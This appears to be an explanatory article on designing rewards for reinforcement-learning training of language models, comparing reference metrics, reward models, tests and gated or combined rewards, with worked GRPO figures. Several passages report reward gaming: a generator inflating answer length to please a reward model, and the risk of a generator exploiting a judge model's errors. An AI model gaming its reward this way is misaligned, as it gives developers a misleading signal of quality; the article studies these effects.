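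Open-ended questions rarely come with a test, so developers usually reward either similarity to a reference or a high score from a model that judges the answer. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained the same three-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on four rewards. Two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was a general reward model that sees no reference. The fourth was PrefBERT, a small model they trained on 19,000 rated answers to score an answer against a reference.

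The table shows how often GPT-4 and human raters gave an answer at least 4 out of 5.

| Training | GPT-4 | People | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| Cross-entropy on the references | 14.1% | 13.4% | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| General reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |

Training with the general reward model made the generator's answers longer, and by step 60 they had reached the maximum length. GPT-4 rated these answers highly, probably because it also tends to give longer answers higher scores, but people liked them less than the untrained model's answers.

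The human ratings call for some caution. The four raters were authors of the paper, although they did not know which model had written each answer. PrefBERT's overall figure of 51.0% is also lower than its figures for the three sets of prompts (55% to 60%), so at least one of these numbers must be wrong, though PrefBERT leads the other rewards either way.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore did worse here than BLEU did in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where it nearly matched a reward model. The references may explain this. Li and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions well, and training it directly on the references made it much worse, so making its outputs more like them was a poor goal. Chang and colleagues started from models with more to learn. Their BLEU reward did not hurt even creative writing, where many different answers are acceptable. The BLEU-trained model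 scored 66.7 and the one trained with a reward model scored 67.2.

### The two kinds side by side

| | Metric-based reward | Task-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must supply | Good references, or a metric trained on ratings | A working task, with a reader, tests or stored answers |
| Near misses | Graded scores, but sometimes in the wrong order | Often the same zero, unless the task gives partial credit |
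| Main source of noise | The choice of reference and the metric's own errors | Readers who vary, and missing or faulty tests |
| Errors that go unpunished | A wrong fact in familiar wording | Anything the reader ignores or the tests omit |
| Readable to people? | Encouraged by good references, but not guaranteed | Only if the reader needs it |

The task sometimes determines which kind of reward can be used. An English description of a program cannot be run, and the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists systems that reward such descriptions for similarity to a reference. For bug fixing, where tests exist, it lists systems that run the code.

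### Why one term can dominate a combined reward

Developers often add several rewards together, with a weight for each. Suppose the total is w₁ times a task reward T plus w₂ times a metric reward M. After subtracting the average for a group of outputs, the advantage is

w₁ · (T − average T) + w₂ · (M − average M)

In a combined reward, each term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread across outputs, so a term that is equal for every output has no influence, however large it is. If half the outputs pass a test, a task reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the BLEU scores of the same outputs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the task term has ten times the influence at equal weights.

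On a harder problem where every output fails, the task term vanishes and BLEU alone determines which outputs to encourage. GRPO then magnifies small differences in BLEU by dividing by the standard deviation. Four failed outputs with BLEU scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. In a group split evenly between passes and failures, the task reward alone would give advantages of only 1 and −1. Training therefore pushes the generator hardest towards the reference's wording on problems it cannot solve.

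A large bonus can also hide useful distinctions. In *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025), a database query that causes an error scores −100. One that runs earns 1 point, plus up to 100 for a partly correct result and another 1,000 for an exact match. If a group contains an exact match, a query with 80 points of partial credit, one with 20, and one that fails to run, the 1,000-point bonus can obscure the 60-point difference between the two partly correct queries.

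| Query | GRPO advantage with the bonus | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.72 | 0.96 |
| 80 points of partial credit | −0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 points of partial credit | −0.53 | −0.06 |
| Error | −0.78 | −1.61 |

With the bonus, training discourages the nearly correct query almost as much as the poor one. But the paper used groups of only two queries. With two outputs, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards gives equal and opposite advantages of a fixed size whenever the rewards differ, so the bonus would make no difference.

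### Ways of combining rewards

One remedy is to rescale the terms to the same spread before adding them. Chang and colleagues did this with BLEU and a reward model, and the average of the two agreed with users' preferences more often than either did alone. They used this average only to compare finished answers, not for training.

Another option is to fit the weights to human ratings, as Scialom and colleagues did. This reduced ROUGE-L's share of the total weight from a third to 23%, and readability rose from 5.94 to 6.96. Yet the models trained with equal and fitted weights both scored 136.4 on the fitted formula. The formula was a better reward than the equal weighting, but its scores did not reflect the one-point difference in readability.

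Pasunuru and Bansal avoided choosing weights for the rewards by alternating between them from one batch to the next. A summariser trained alternately on ROUGE-L and on logical consistency with the reference reached a ROUGE-L score of 37.13, compared with 36.66 for one trained on ROUGE-L alone. Alternating does not fully solve the scaling problem. Two small updates, one for each reward, add up to roughly one update for their sum, so the reward with the larger spread still changes the generator more.

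A gate instead makes one requirement a condition for earning any other reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* used one to train models to follow instructions such as "write a summary within 300 words". A program can check the length, but a bad 200-word summary would pass. In early experiments, rewarding only the check lowered the quality of the answers. For models that reason before answering, the final reward was therefore 0 if the answer failed the check, and 1 plus a reward model's score between 0 and 1 if it passed. This meant that high quality could not make up for breaking the instruction.

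The table follows one model with eight billion parameters through two successive stages of training.

| Stage | Instructions followed (IFEval) | Quality judged by GPT-4 (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 66.3 | 71.7 |
| After training on the reward model | 45.5 | 89.9 |
| After training on the gated reward | 83.3 | 86.3 |

The reward model improved judged quality but made the generator worse at following exact instructions. The gated reward more than reversed that decline, while judged quality fell by only 3.6 points.

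Combining rewards also matters when code must both work and be safe. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), rewarding programs only for passing safety checks produced safer code that worked less often, so the full method also rewards passing unit tests. *Reward Blindness* (2026) describes a query-writing system whose reward combines the result of running the query with word overlap and a model's judgement. But another such system, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, is rewarded only for the result, because its developers found that additional terms made training unstable.

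### Where the boundary blurs

Checking a mathematics answer against a stored one compares the output with a reference, as BLEU does. It works as a task reward because a correct answer has few acceptable forms. The same exact-match rule failed for Wei and colleagues' patches because a bug can have many correct fixes. For database queries, the usual reward also needs a reference, but it compares the results of running the generated query and the reference query, so the wording does not matter.

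A judge model can also supply the reward by predicting task success. In *SWE-World* (2026), a language model takes a proposed fix and the tests, writes a predicted test report, and then assigns a pass or a fail, all without running any code. A generator could learn to exploit errors in these predictions, as it would with any learned metric.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the quality of such a judge matters. The researchers trained judges to predict whether an attempted fix would pass its tests. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7% and 4.5%. But when their scores were used as rewards, one judge supported steady learning and the other made training collapse.

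To pick the best attempt, a judge only has to rank a good one first. When its scores are used as rewards, they affect every attempt, so the judge also has to separate the remaining successes from the failures and give scores that match the real chance of success. The second judge was worse at both. With a better judge, Shum and colleagues reached a success rate 3 points higher than with test results alone, probably because the judge's graded scores distinguish between attempts that get the same test result.

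Whether a scorer counts as a metric or a task can depend on how the text will be used. Tebbifakhr and colleagues produced translations for a sentiment classifier, so "It's good!" was adequate. If the translations were for people, the same classifier would be a very poor measure of quality.
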